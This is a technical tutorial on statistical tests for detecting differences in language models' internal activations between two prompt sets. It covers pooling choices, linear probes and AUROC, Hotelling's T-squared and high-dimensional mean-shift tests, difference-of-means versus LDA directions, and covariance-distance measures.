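# Detecting changes in the internal representations of AI models across input distributions

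## What is compared when two sets of prompts are compared

An AI model that reads text or images converts each input into long lists of numbers, called internal activations, before it produces any output. Researchers compare these activations to learn whether a model processes one kind of input differently from another. They record the activations for a set of inputs of each kind, then use a statistical test to decide whether the two sets of activations differ by more than chance would produce. Most of the statistical methods are older than language models. Detecting a difference is easier than working out what it shows about the model.

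In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) compared 100 sentences about computer science, such as "Time complexity measures how an algorithm's runtime grows with input size", with 100 from Shakespeare, such as "Brevity is the soul of wit." They passed all the sentences through GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, with its weights frozen, and then did the same with BERT-large, an older and much smaller model. Each sentence became a single vector, with 2,880 numbers in GPT-OSS-20B and 1,024 in BERT-large. The models represent the two sets differently, as expected, but what "differently" means here depends on several choices made before any test.

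### From a prompt to a vector

A language model first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each token position has a running vector called the residual stream, which each successive layer reads from and adds to. Within a layer, one part, usually attention, brings in information from other positions, and another, the feed-forward step, processes each position separately. A 20-token prompt in a 30-layer model produces 600 residual-stream vectors, counting only the state after each layer.

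The researcher has to choose a site at which to read the model's representations, meaning a layer, a component within it and a token position. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026), in *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?*, recorded three components at every layer of five models: the update from the token-mixing step, the update from the feed-forward step, and the residual stream after both. A difference between two sets of prompts is always a difference at some site, and a search over a hundred sites will find a few large differences by chance.

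For a prompt with token vectors $h_1,\dots,h_T$, researchers commonly use either the last token's vector, $h_T$, or the average over all tokens, $\bar h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$, which is called mean pooling. In a model that predicts the next token, attention only runs backwards, so the last token is the only position with access to the entire prompt. (In BERT, every position has access to the entire prompt.) Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad used the last token's vector, while Ponde and colleagues applied mean pooling to the final-layer vectors of each sentence.

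The last-token vector is the state from which the model will produce its next token. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) uses the vector at that position because it reflects the system prompt and the user's question but none of the answer. Comparing last-token vectors shows whether two sets of prompts leave the model in different states just before it responds. Comparing vectors averaged over the text shows whether processing differed across the text as a whole. Individual words contribute a good deal to these averages. For example, if "algorithm" appears in every third computer science sentence, its vectors affect the average for that set.

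Last-token vectors are sensitive to punctuation and position, since the last token may be a full stop in one set and a question mark in the other. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) attributes its poorer results with last-token vectors to this sensitivity. Averaging over tokens dilutes a signal that only a few tokens carry, as *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) notes. It also makes the spread of the vectors depend on prompt length. If the $T$ token vectors in a prompt varied independently with variance $\sigma^2$ in some coordinate, their average would have variance $\sigma^2/T$. Real tokens are not independent, but longer prompts still tend to give averages that vary less, so two sets that differ only in length can show a covariance difference.

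### The null hypothesis and the p-value

Running the same prompt through the model twice under the same settings produces the same activation vector, so the chance in these comparisons comes from the choice of prompts. The 100 Shakespeare sentences represent a larger population of sentences that the researchers might have picked, and the test is about that population. Here the population is not well defined, because Ponde and colleagues compiled short, canonical sentences from Wikipedia and other public sources, and famous lines are not a random sample of the plays.

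Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the activation vectors of the $n$ prompts in one set and $y_1,\dots,y_m$ those of the $m$ prompts in the other, each with $d$ coordinates. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the distributions from which the two samples come, with means $\mu_P$ and $\mu_Q$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_P$ and $\Sigma_Q$. The diagonal of a covariance matrix holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries record how pairs of coordinates vary together. The sample versions for the $x$ set are

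$$\hat\mu_P=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n x_i,\qquad \hat\Sigma_P=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^n (x_i-\hat\mu_P)(x_i-\hat\mu_P)^\top .$$

In the GPT-OSS-20B case, $n=m=100$ and $d=2{,}880$. The covariance matrix has more than 4.1 million distinct entries, and the researcher has 100 sentences to estimate them from.

The two-sample null hypothesis is $H_0: P=Q$. Some tests check only part of it, either $\mu_P=\mu_Q$ (no mean shift) or $\Sigma_P=\Sigma_Q$ (no covariance difference). Both equalities follow from $P=Q$, but two distributions can have the same mean and covariance and still differ in shape.

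*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the procedure in four steps. The researcher first chooses a significance level $\alpha$, often 0.05, and then computes a statistic $\hat t$ that tends to be large when the samples differ. The third step is to compute the p-value, $\Pr(T\ge \hat t \mid H_0)$, which is the probability of a statistic at least that large if the null hypothesis $H_0$ is true. Finally, the researcher rejects $H_0$ if the p-value is below $\alpha$. Computing the p-value requires knowing the statistic's distribution under $H_0$. One way to estimate this distribution is to shuffle the set labels many times and recompute the statistic each time. This requires the data to be exchangeable, meaning that relabelling them leaves their joint distribution unchanged under $H_0$.

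The false positive rate is how often a test rejects the null hypothesis when it is true. If the test's assumptions hold, $\alpha$ caps this rate. A test can also miss a real difference. Its power is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size.

A p-value is calculated as if the null hypothesis and every other assumption in the analysis were true, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. A p-value of 0.01 therefore does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 1% chance of being true, and a small value may mean that one of the other assumptions failed. If a researcher wrote 100 prompts by filling in five templates and then counted them as 100 independent observations, the p-value could be tiny even if the null hypothesis were true.

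A small p-value also doesn't show that a difference is large. Greenland and colleagues imagine two trials in which the observed difference between groups is exactly 3. In one the standard error is 2 and the p-value is 0.13; in the other the standard error is 1 and the p-value is 0.003. The effect size, meaning the magnitude of the difference, is the same in both trials, and only the precision differs. Confusing p-values with effect sizes is common even among people with advanced statistical training, according to *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies.

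### Linear probes and AUROC

In much of the work on activations, researchers train linear probes and do not mention two-sample tests. A linear probe is a linear classifier that uses a prompt's activation vector $h$ to predict a label, such as which set the prompt came from. It computes a score $w^\top h+b$, where $w$ is a direction in activation space and $b$ is a constant. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the method to Alain and Bengio in 2016. The mean-pooled version scores every token and averages the scores, which is equivalent to scoring the average vector because the probe is linear.

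The probe has to face prompts that it did not see in training. With 200 vectors in 2,880 dimensions, some linear rule will almost always separate the two sets perfectly, even if a coin toss assigned the labels. Accuracy on held-out prompts has no such problem, and checking whether it beats guessing amounts to an indirect two-sample test, as Ramdas and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, point out. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give its approximate power. If the trained classifier's true accuracy is $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ and there are $n_{\text{te}}$ held-out examples, then

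$$\text{power}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{n_{\text{te}}}-\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)/2}{\sqrt{\tfrac14-\varepsilon^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At $\alpha=0.05$, a probe that is right 60% of the time leads to a rejection in about 64% of experiments with 100 held-out prompts. A probe that is right 52% of the time, which is next to useless for telling individual prompts apart, gets there in about 11% of experiments with 100 prompts and in 99% with 10,000.

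It therefore helps to report a measure that does not grow with the number of prompts. The usual one for probes is AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. If the scores in both sets follow normal distributions with equal spread, a gap of one standard deviation between their means gives an AUROC of 0.76, and a gap of 0.2 standard deviations gives 0.56.

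Agarwal (2026), in *PoolBench*, compared 19 ways of pooling a passage into one vector, using 17 concepts and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Averaged over concepts and models, AUROC was 0.764 for the last token and 0.770 for the mean over tokens. It was 0.502 for the first token, which is a start marker that carries nothing specific to the passage. The last token's score varied more across models (0.751 to 0.777, against 0.767 to 0.775 for the mean). For sentiment alone, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language* (2026) reports gains of 0.006 to 0.015 from averaging, none of them significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025), in *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, working with BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, found that different ways of building the vector could change probe results even within one architecture.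 The last token and the mean are about equally good on average for detecting a label, but they can still carry different information about the prompt.

A good AUROC also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe found. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) repeats this warning, which goes back to Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Before the Word*. Agarwal's results are consistent with it. She also pushed the models' activations along the concept directions to see whether the concept became more frequent in the generated text. The pooling rule that ranked second in detection had an effect near or below zero in two of the three models.

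### Sets, single inputs and models

Whether two sets of inputs differ is easy to confuse with two neighbouring questions. One asks whether a single new input looks unusual against a reference set. Ponde and colleagues do this with image classifiers: they average the activations for a set of Indian street scenes and then measure how far each new image, Indian or Turkish, departs from that average. Every image gets its own score. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection, and it borrows the same statistics. The Mahalanobis distance, whose square is

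$$(h-\hat\mu_P)^\top\hat\Sigma_P^{-1}(h-\hat\mu_P),$$

measures how far an input $h$ lies from the mean, relative to the spread in each direction. With the mean of another set in place of $h$, the same formula measures a mean shift.

A difference between two sets can be detectable even when it is too small to show which set a single prompt came from. Suppose the means of two sets differ by 0.2 standard deviations along one direction, and the sets don't differ otherwise. Nobody could reliably assign a single prompt to its set, since the AUROC is only 0.56. But with 1,000 prompts in each set, the gap between the sample means along that direction is about 4.5 standard errors, and a test along that direction would almost certainly detect it.

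The other related question is whether two models differ on the same prompts. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares the completions that two models give to the same prompts, to tell whether a provider has compressed, watermarked, fine-tuned or replaced the model it claims to serve. Comparing activations across models requires different tools, because coordinate 17 in one model need not correspond to anything in another, and the vectors may differ in length (2,880 against 1,024 in the Shakespeare experiment). Measures such as centred kernel alignment avoid this problem by comparing the pattern of similarities among the inputs in each model. Detecting a change across input distributions means comparing two sets of prompts within a single fixed model.

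### Different text, different activations

A more basic difficulty with the null hypothesis $P=Q$ is that it is false for most pairs of prompt sets before anyone runs the model. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that in a standard decoder-only transformer, the kind that predicts the next token, two different prompts almost surely produce different last-token states at the final layer. The distance between the two states is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the model's weights, so it is either zero for all possible weights or zero only on a set of measure zero. It is not zero for all weights, because one can construct weights that give the two prompts different states. Random initialisation therefore avoids the measure-zero set with probability one, and gradient descent with ordinary step sizes does not lead into it.

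Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for counterexamples by comparing the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs. They counted two states as identical if they were within one millionth of each other, and found no identical pair in any model or layer they checked. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last. Someone could still engineer a collision, for instance by giving two vocabulary items the same embedding. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof from internal states to output probabilities, under the same assumptions.

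If distinct prompts never share a vector, then two sources that supply different text must produce different distributions of vectors. Adding a trailing space to every prompt in one set is enough to make $P=Q$ false at the last token. The theorem does not cover averages over tokens, but different words also contribute different vectors to an average, so exact equality is very unlikely. A test that can detect any difference between distributions will therefore reject $P=Q$ once the sample is large enough. For the computer science and Shakespeare sentences, a researcher learns little from a rejection without an effect size, beyond the fact that the sentences differed and that 100 of each were enough to detect it.

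Researchers comparing two sets of prompts have to specify what kind of difference would be interesting. They might set a minimum effect size, or use a closer pair as a yardstick, as Ponde and colleagues do when they compare information security with the theory of computation. They might also test whether the activations reveal more than the wording does. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad ran this last test on exam questions that they had sorted by subject into knowledge and reasoning. A classifier given only the text of the prompts predicted the label nearly as well as one given the activations, whose advantage was not significant in any of the five models. They do not take this as proof that the models lack such a distinction, because the study had only 16 exam subjects as independent units and could have missed a moderate effect.

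## Tests for a shift in the mean

A researcher can estimate the mean shift $\delta=\mu_P-\mu_Q$ by averaging the activation vectors in each set and subtracting one average from the other, which gives $\hat\delta=\hat\mu_P-\hat\mu_Q$. The mean is a sensible place to start because it affects what a linear probe can learn. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) cites a theorem by Belrose and colleagues that if two classes have the same mean, no linear predictor beats a constant guess on a convex loss, such as the logistic regression loss.

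### The squared distance between two averages

The obvious measure of the shift is the squared length $\|\hat\delta\|^2$, the sum of the squared differences over all $d$ coordinates. Its expected value is positive even when both sets come from the same distribution. In coordinate $k$, the average of $n$ independent values with variance $\sigma_{P,k}^2$ has variance $\sigma_{P,k}^2/n$, so the difference between the two averages has variance $\sigma_{P,k}^2/n+\sigma_{Q,k}^2/m$. The expected square of any random quantity is its squared mean plus its variance. Adding up the coordinates gives

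$$\mathbb E\,\|\hat\delta\|^2=\|\delta\|^2+\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_P)}{n}+\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_Q)}{m},$$

where the trace, $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$, is the sum of the variances on the diagonal of the covariance matrix. If there is no true shift and the sets share a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the expected squared distance is $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)\left(\frac1n+\frac1m\right)$.

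Suppose that $d=4{,}096$, a common width for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, that the coordinates vary independently with variance 1, and that each set has 100 prompts. Chance alone then gives an expected squared distance of $4{,}096\times 0.02\approx 81.9$. If the coordinates are also normally distributed, the standard deviation of the squared distance is $0.02\sqrt{2\times4{,}096}\approx1.8$, so about 95% of pairs of samples from a single population give a value between 78 and 86. With 25 prompts in each set, the expected value would be 328. Squared distances from studies with different numbers of prompts are therefore comparable only after subtracting the value expected by chance from each.

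A true shift of 0.1 standard deviations in every coordinate adds $4{,}096\times0.01\approx41$ to the expected squared distance, which puts it more than 22 standard deviations above chance. A shift of one full standard deviation in a single coordinate adds only 1, or about half a standard deviation. At $\alpha=0.05$, a test based on the squared distance would detect this shift about 14% of the time, against a false positive rate of 5%. In a t-test on that coordinate alone, the difference of 1 would have a standard error of $\sqrt{0.02}\approx0.14$, giving a z-score of about 7. The squared distance usually misses the shift because it includes noise from the other 4,095 coordinates.

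### Hotelling's T-squared

The classical test for a difference between two mean vectors is Hotelling's T-squared, which dates from 1931 and extends the t-test to several coordinates. It begins by pooling the two sample covariance matrices:

$$S=\frac{(n-1)\hat\Sigma_P+(m-1)\hat\Sigma_Q}{n+m-2}.$$

The statistic weights the difference between the averages by the inverse of this matrix,

$$T^2=\frac{nm}{n+m}\,\hat\delta^\top S^{-1}\hat\delta .$$

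If both sets are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix and the same mean, then

$$\frac{n+m-d-1}{d\,(n+m-2)}\,T^2\sim F_{d,\;n+m-d-1},$$

and the p-value comes from the F distribution.

Multiplying by the inverse covariance scales the difference in each direction relative to the chance variation in that direction, and it accounts for correlations between coordinates. Equivalently, $T^2$ is the largest $t^2$ that can be obtained by projecting every activation vector onto a single direction $w$ and computing the ordinary two-sample t statistic for the projected values.

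With more dimensions than prompts, this search always succeeds, so its success is not evidence of a shift. Subtracting each set's average makes the vectors in that set sum to zero, which leaves at most $n+m-2$ linearly independent vectors, or 198 in the example. The matrix $S$ therefore has zero variance in at least 3,898 of the 4,096 dimensions and has no inverse. Along some of those directions, the two averages differ but the vectors within each set do not vary, so $t$ is infinite. A linear probe can separate 200 training vectors perfectly under random labels for the same reason. Computing $T^2$ in 4,096 dimensions requires at least 4,098 prompts.

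Hotelling's test would still perform poorly with only a few more prompts than that. Bai and Saranadasa (1996), in *Effect of High Dimension*, used it as their main example of a classical method that loses power in high dimensions. It loses power because it inverts $S$, a poor estimate of the covariance matrix. If every true variance is 1 and there are twice as many degrees of freedom as dimensions, random-matrix theory puts the eigenvalues of $S$ (its variances along its own principal directions) between about 0.09 and 2.9. Sampling error alone then causes the inverse to give some directions nearly twelve times the weight they should have.

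With 100 prompts in each set, Hotelling's test is almost certain to detect a mean shift of one standard deviation in a single coordinate if that coordinate is the only one in the data. If the researcher adds 149 coordinates of pure noise, the test can still be computed, but it detects the shift only about a third of the time.

### When there are more dimensions than prompts

One solution is to reduce the dimension before running Hotelling's test. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the pooled activations vary most, and the researcher runs the test on only the first few. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad fit PCA without using the set labels and keep enough components to explain 95% of the variance. Leaving out the labels matters because components chosen to separate the sets would bias the test toward finding a shift. However, PCA ranks directions by variance,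 which may be unrelated to the shift. A model could separate the two sets perfectly along a direction with very little variance, and the test would miss the shift because that direction would be among the discarded components.

Another option is to keep all the dimensions but stabilise the covariance matrix by adding a constant to its diagonal, replacing $S$ with $S+\lambda I$. Statisticians call this shrinkage, or ridge regularisation. The inverse now exists, and no direction can get a weight above $1/\lambda$. As $\lambda$ grows, the statistic approaches a rescaled version of the plain squared distance. The F distribution no longer applies, so the p-value usually comes from shuffling the set labels instead. The result also depends on $\lambda$. In OLMo 3 7B, one of the models Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad studied, the largest difference was at layer 21, 20 or 6, depending on which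 of three ridge strengths was used.

Bai and Saranadasa dropped the inverse covariance altogether. Their statistic is the squared distance minus an estimate of its chance part,

$$M=\|\hat\delta\|^2-\Big(\frac1n+\frac1m\Big)\operatorname{tr}(S),$$

which has expected value $\|\delta\|^2$, and so is zero on average when there is no shift. Estimating the trace takes only $d$ variances, where Hotelling's test needs every entry of the matrix. The theory behind the test still required $d$ to grow no faster than the number of observations.

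Chen and Qin (2010), in *A two-sample test for high-dimensional data with applications to gene-set testing*, removed that restriction by looking at where the bias comes from. The squared length of an average is itself an average of dot products: $\|\hat\mu_P\|^2=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,j}x_i^\top x_j$. When $i\neq j$ the two vectors are independent, and their dot product has expected value $\|\mu_P\|^2$. When $i=j$ the expected value is $\|\mu_P\|^2+\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_P)$. All the bias is in the terms that multiply a vector by itself, so Chen and Qin leave them out:

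$$C=\frac{\sum_{i\ne j}x_i^\top x_j}{n(n-1)}+\frac{\sum_{i\ne j}y_i^\top y_j}{m(m-1)}-\frac{2\sum_{i,j}x_i^\top y_j}{nm}.$$

The expected value of $C$ is exactly $\|\delta\|^2$, even if the two covariance matrices differ. Under the null hypothesis its variance is approximately

$$\frac{2\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_P^2)}{n(n-1)}+\frac{2\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_Q^2)}{m(m-1)}+\frac{4\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_P\Sigma_Q)}{nm},$$

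which gives a standard deviation of 1.8 in the 4,096-dimensional example, as before. Dividing $C$ by an estimate of its standard deviation gives a statistic that is approximately standard normal when $d$ and the sample sizes are large, provided that a few directions do not hold most of the variance.

Chen and Qin designed the test for gene expression data, where the ratio of variables to samples resembles that of activation data. They compared 37 leukaemia patients of one molecular subclass with 42 of another, on sets of up to about 2,100 genes. As a check, they split the 42 patients at random into two halves and tested the halves against each other. The p-values were close to uniform, as expected when the groups don't differ. The same check works with prompts from a single distribution, split at random into two halves.

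They also give a version for paired data, which suits experiments that show the model each prompt in two forms. The researcher subtracts one vector in each pair from the other and tests whether the average difference is zero. If corresponding coordinates in a pair have a correlation of 0.9, the part of the squared distance due to chance in the example falls from 81.9 to 8.2, because the subtraction removes most of the variation between prompts.

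Without the inverse covariance, though, coordinates with high variance count for more than those with low variance. If one of the 4,096 coordinates has a standard deviation of 100 instead of 1, the standard deviation of the squared distance rises from 1.8 to about 283, and the shift of 0.1 in every coordinate, which added 41, becomes undetectable. Dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation fixes this case without requiring the full inverse. *Two-Sample Behrens-Fisher Problem for High-Dimensional Data* (Feng, Zou and colleagues, 2015) proposes a test of this kind, whose result does not change when a coordinate is rescaled, and explains why such tests need their own bias correction. The method still ignores correlations between coordinates.

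Finally, a researcher can run a separate t-test on each coordinate and correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides $\alpha$ by $d$, which keeps the probability of any false rejection below $\alpha$. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and controls the expected share of false rejections among all rejections. With 4,096 coordinates and $\alpha=0.05$, Bonferroni requires a z-score of about 4.4. The single shifted coordinate has a z-score of 7, well above this threshold. Separate tests also identify which coordinate moved, which a test on the total distance cannot do.

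These approaches have different blind spots, as the approximate detection rates for the example show:

| True shift | Squared distance | t-tests with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 SD in every coordinate | over 99% | 40% |
| 1 SD in one coordinate | 14% | 99% |
| 1 SD along a direction spread evenly over all coordinates | 14% | 6% |

Chen and Qin's simulations show the same trade-off between the first two kinds of shift. With 1,000 coordinates and 30 observations in each group, they shifted 6 coordinates by about 0.93 standard deviations. The t-tests with a Bonferroni correction detected this shift in 84% of runs, and Chen and Qin's test detected it in 41%. When they shifted 44 coordinates by about 0.56 standard deviations, with 20 observations in each group, the t-tests detected the shift in 31% of runs and their test detected it in 85%.

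The last row of the table shows a problem for language models, which may not store each feature in a single coordinate. Much research on activations assumes that features correspond to directions involving many coordinates. A shift of one standard deviation, spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, is only 1/64 of a standard deviation in each. With 100 prompts per set, a researcher who knew the direction beforehand could project onto it and get a z-score of about 7. If the direction is unknown, the squared-distance test needs about 450 prompts per set to reach 80% power. A non-significant result from 100 prompts per set is therefore weak evidence that the model treats the two sets alike.

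### The mean-shift ratio

Squared distance depends on the scale of the activations, which can vary a great deal from layer to layer. To compare sites, Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad divide it by the total variance within the two sets:

$$R=\frac{\|\hat\mu_P-\hat\mu_Q\|^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma_P)+\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma_Q)}.$$

They compute this mean-shift ratio, $R$, after PCA and add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. Multiplying every activation by 10 leaves $R$ unchanged. A value of 1 means the squared distance between the two sets' means equals the sum of their variances.

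The ratio is biased upward, like its numerator. If the two sets have equal traces, chance alone gives a ratio of about $\frac12\left(\frac1n+\frac1m\right)$, or 0.01 with 100 independent prompts in each. The shift of 0.1 standard deviations in every coordinate adds only 0.005 to that, even though it is 22 standard deviations above chance. The size of $R$ is therefore a poor guide to significance, which Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad assess by permuting labels.

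$R$ can also rise when the averages have not moved. If every standard deviation halves, the denominator falls to a quarter of its value and $R$ quadruples. If $R$ is larger at layer 20 than at layer 10, the two sets may be further apart at layer 20, or the activations within each set may be more alike, and we can't tell which from $R$ alone. With mean pooling, longer prompts can also raise $R$ with no change in processing. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad therefore report the numerator and denominator separately. They also report the effective rank, a measure of how many directions the activations spread over, but warn against dividing by it because a falling rank would then inflate the result further.

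Because the denominator sums the variance over all directions, a large shift along one direction can leave $R$ almost unchanged. In the 4,096-dimensional example, a shift of four standard deviations in one coordinate adds only $16/8{,}192\approx0.002$ to $R$, though the two sets would hardly overlap in that coordinate. In a control experiment, Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad added an artificial site with a shift of up to four standard deviations along a random direction. The ratio did not select that site for any of the ten directions they tried.

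### Raw and whitened directions

Researchers also use the direction of $\hat\delta$ as a probe, scoring each activation vector $h$ with $\hat\delta^\top h$. Marks and Tegmark call this a mass-mean probe, and it is also known as difference-in-means. When the vector is used to shift a model's activations, the method is called contrastive activation addition. Training the probe only requires computing two averages, and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) still uses it alongside support vector machines and logistic regression.

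Detecting a shift is easier than estimating its direction. In the example with a shift of 0.1 in every coordinate, the true shift has length 6.4 and the noise in $\hat\delta$ has length about 9. The cosine of the angle between $\hat\delta$ and the true direction is therefore only about 0.58, even though there is no doubt that the mean shifted. For the shift of one standard deviation in one coordinate, the cosine is 0.11.

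Whitening the activations first, by multiplying every vector by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, gives a different probe. It makes all directions uncorrelated and equally variable. The shift becomes $\Sigma^{-1/2}\delta$, whose length is the Mahalanobis distance between the two means, $\sqrt{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$. Hotelling's $T^2$ is the square of this distance, estimated from the samples and multiplied by $nm/(n+m)$. Projecting the whitened activations onto the whitened shift gives $\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$, the score used in linear discriminant analysis (LDA). If both sets are normal with covariance $\Sigma$, no other linear score separates them better, and the gap between the average scores, in standard deviations, equals the Mahalanobis distance. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) uses the same quantity, $\alpha\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}$, to express how detectable a vector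 $\alpha v$ should be when added to a model's residual stream.

The raw and whitened directions agree when the shift lies along a principal axis of the covariance matrix, or when all directions have equal variance. They differ when the shift has components in both high-variance and low-variance directions. Suppose the mean moves by 1 in each of two independent coordinates, one with a standard deviation of 10 and the other with a standard deviation of 1. The raw direction weights them equally, so the noisy coordinate dominates the score, and the means of the two sets are only 0.2 standard deviations apart. LDA gives the noisy coordinate a hundredth of the weight of the other, which increases the gap to 1.0 standard deviations.

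Marks and Tegmark advise care when using LDA or logistic regression to find the direction of a feature. If a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated property along another that is not at right angles to it, the unrelated property adds noise to the truth score. A classifier reduces this noise by tilting away from the second direction, which improves its accuracy but moves it off the truth direction. The difference of means does not tilt this way if the unrelated property is equally common among true and false statements. Marks and Tegmark also prove that with unlimited normally distributed data and equal covariances, logistic regression finds the same direction as LDA.

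In practice, the LDA direction can be far from the raw difference of means. Fonseca Rivera and Africa report a cosine of 0.241 between the two, compared with 0.856 between the logistic regression direction and the raw difference. In theory, LDA and logistic regression should give the same direction, so estimation error or regularisation probably accounts for much of the discrepancy. Strong regularisation pulls logistic regression towards the raw difference, while LDA requires inverting an estimated covariance matrix. The choice of measure also affects where a difference appears to be. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad compared their mean-shift ratio with a regularised whitened distance in five models at three ridge strengths, and the two measures selected different sites in all 15 cases.

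LDA tends to do better than the raw difference in means on data like its training data, and worse on other data. *How well do truth probes generalise?* trained about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat using 18 datasets. LDA beat the raw difference on the dataset it was trained on, but it generalised worse than any other method, and a difference-of-means probe generalised best. In a comment on the post, Marks said he had seen the same pattern in his own experiments. Some of LDA's poor generalisation may come from too little training data rather than from whitening itself. Each probe had 400 training questions for activations with 5,120 dimensions, far too few to estimate the covariance matrix well.

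Marks and Tegmark also tested how much each direction affects the model's output. They took directions from true and false statements about cities and added them to the activations for false statements about Spanish vocabulary. A score of 0 means nothing changed, and 1 means the model called the false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B the raw difference scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13, although the two probes classified the vocabulary statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model they scored 0.58 and 0.55. A raw difference between probable and improbable text, with no factual content, scored 0.70 in the smaller model. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because the true vocabulary statements tended to be the probable ones (the correlation was 0.95). A high score therefore does not show that a direction represents truth in particular.

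## Tests for a change in spread or in the whole distribution

Two prompt sets can have the same mean activation vector and still differ. Suppose the activations at some site have only two coordinates, and each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1 in both sets. In $P$ the coordinates are independent, so a plot of the activation vectors is a round cloud. In $Q$ they have a correlation of 0.9, which stretches the cloud along the diagonal, giving it a standard deviation of 1.38 along the diagonal and 0.32 across it. Comparing the means does not detect this difference, and neither does comparing the sets one coordinate at a time.

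A linear probe fails on these sets. In any direction, the scores for both sets spread symmetrically around the same value, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. The theorem of Belrose and colleagues implies that, with enough data, logistic regression gives every prompt the same prediction. A well-chosen direction with an off-centre cut-off would be right about 63% of the time, but logistic regression does not find it. A simple nonlinear rule that assigns a prompt to $Q$ whenever the two coordinates differ by less than 0.7 is right about 75% of the time.

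The probe would also succeed if it had the product of the two coordinates as a third input, because the average product is 0 in $P$ and 0.9 in $Q$. For centred activations, a covariance difference is a mean shift in the products of coordinates. Many of the tests below likewise transform the activations and then compare averages. However, there are $d(d+1)/2$ distinct products, which is 1,275 in 50 dimensions and about 8.4 million in 4,096.

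### The distance between two covariance matrices

The Frobenius norm of a matrix, $\|A\|_F$, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Ponde and colleagues compare covariance matrices with the normalised Frobenius distance,

$$\tilde F=\frac{\|\hat\Sigma_P-\hat\Sigma_Q\|_F}{\tfrac12\left(\|\hat\Sigma_P\|_F+\|\hat\Sigma_Q\|_F\right)}.$$

It is 0 when the two matrices are identical, and $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ when they have equal norms but the sets vary in entirely different directions.

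Two samples from the same distribution give a value far from zero. Take 100 prompts per set and 50 independent, normally distributed coordinates with variance 1, so the true covariance matrix is the identity. Each diagonal entry of a sample covariance matrix then has a sampling variance of $2/99$, and each off-diagonal entry has one of $1/99$. Over 50 diagonal and 2,450 off-diagonal entries, this adds up to about 25.8. The squared norm of a sample covariance matrix is therefore about $50+25.8=75.8$, and the squared distance between two of them is about $2\times25.8=51.5$. The ratio is

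$$\tilde F\approx\sqrt{51.5/75.8}\approx0.82,$$

although the true distance is zero. It would take about 10,000 prompts per set to bring this chance value down to 0.1. With 100 prompts per set and 4,096 dimensions, it is 1.40, almost the same as for two sets with nothing in common.

Real activations usually have a lower chance value because a few directions hold much of the variance. Effective rank measures this concentration. One common definition is

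$$r(\Sigma)=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)},$$

which equals $d$ if all directions have the same variance and 1 if a single direction has all of it. For normal data with $n$ prompts in each set, the chance value depends on the covariance matrix only through its effective rank:

$$\tilde F_0\approx\sqrt{\frac{2a}{1+a}},\qquad a=\frac{r+1}{n-1}.$$

With an effective rank of 10 and 100 prompts per set, the distance expected by chance is 0.45. Without knowing the effective rank, a reader can't tell whether a reported distance of 0.45 is large. Ponde and colleagues reduce the activations to 50 principal components and compare $\tilde F$ with its values under 1,000 random relabellings, which accounts for the chance value. The researcher should first subtract each set's own mean, because otherwise a mean shift alone can cause false positives.

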